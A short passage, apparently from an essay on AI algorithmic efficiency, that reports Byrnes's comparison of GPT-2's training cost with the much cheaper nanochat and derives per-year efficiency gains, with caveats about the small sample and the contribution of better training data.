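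Training prices are closer to what efficiency studies are meant to measure. Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small open project that reached similar benchmark performance for $73 seven years later. The cost fell about 600-fold, or 2.5× per year. Removing his estimate of a sixfold fall in hardware costs leaves 1.9× per year. A threefold error in either price would change that rate by only 17%, but the comparison covers only two models, and Byrnes thinks better training data contributed substantially.
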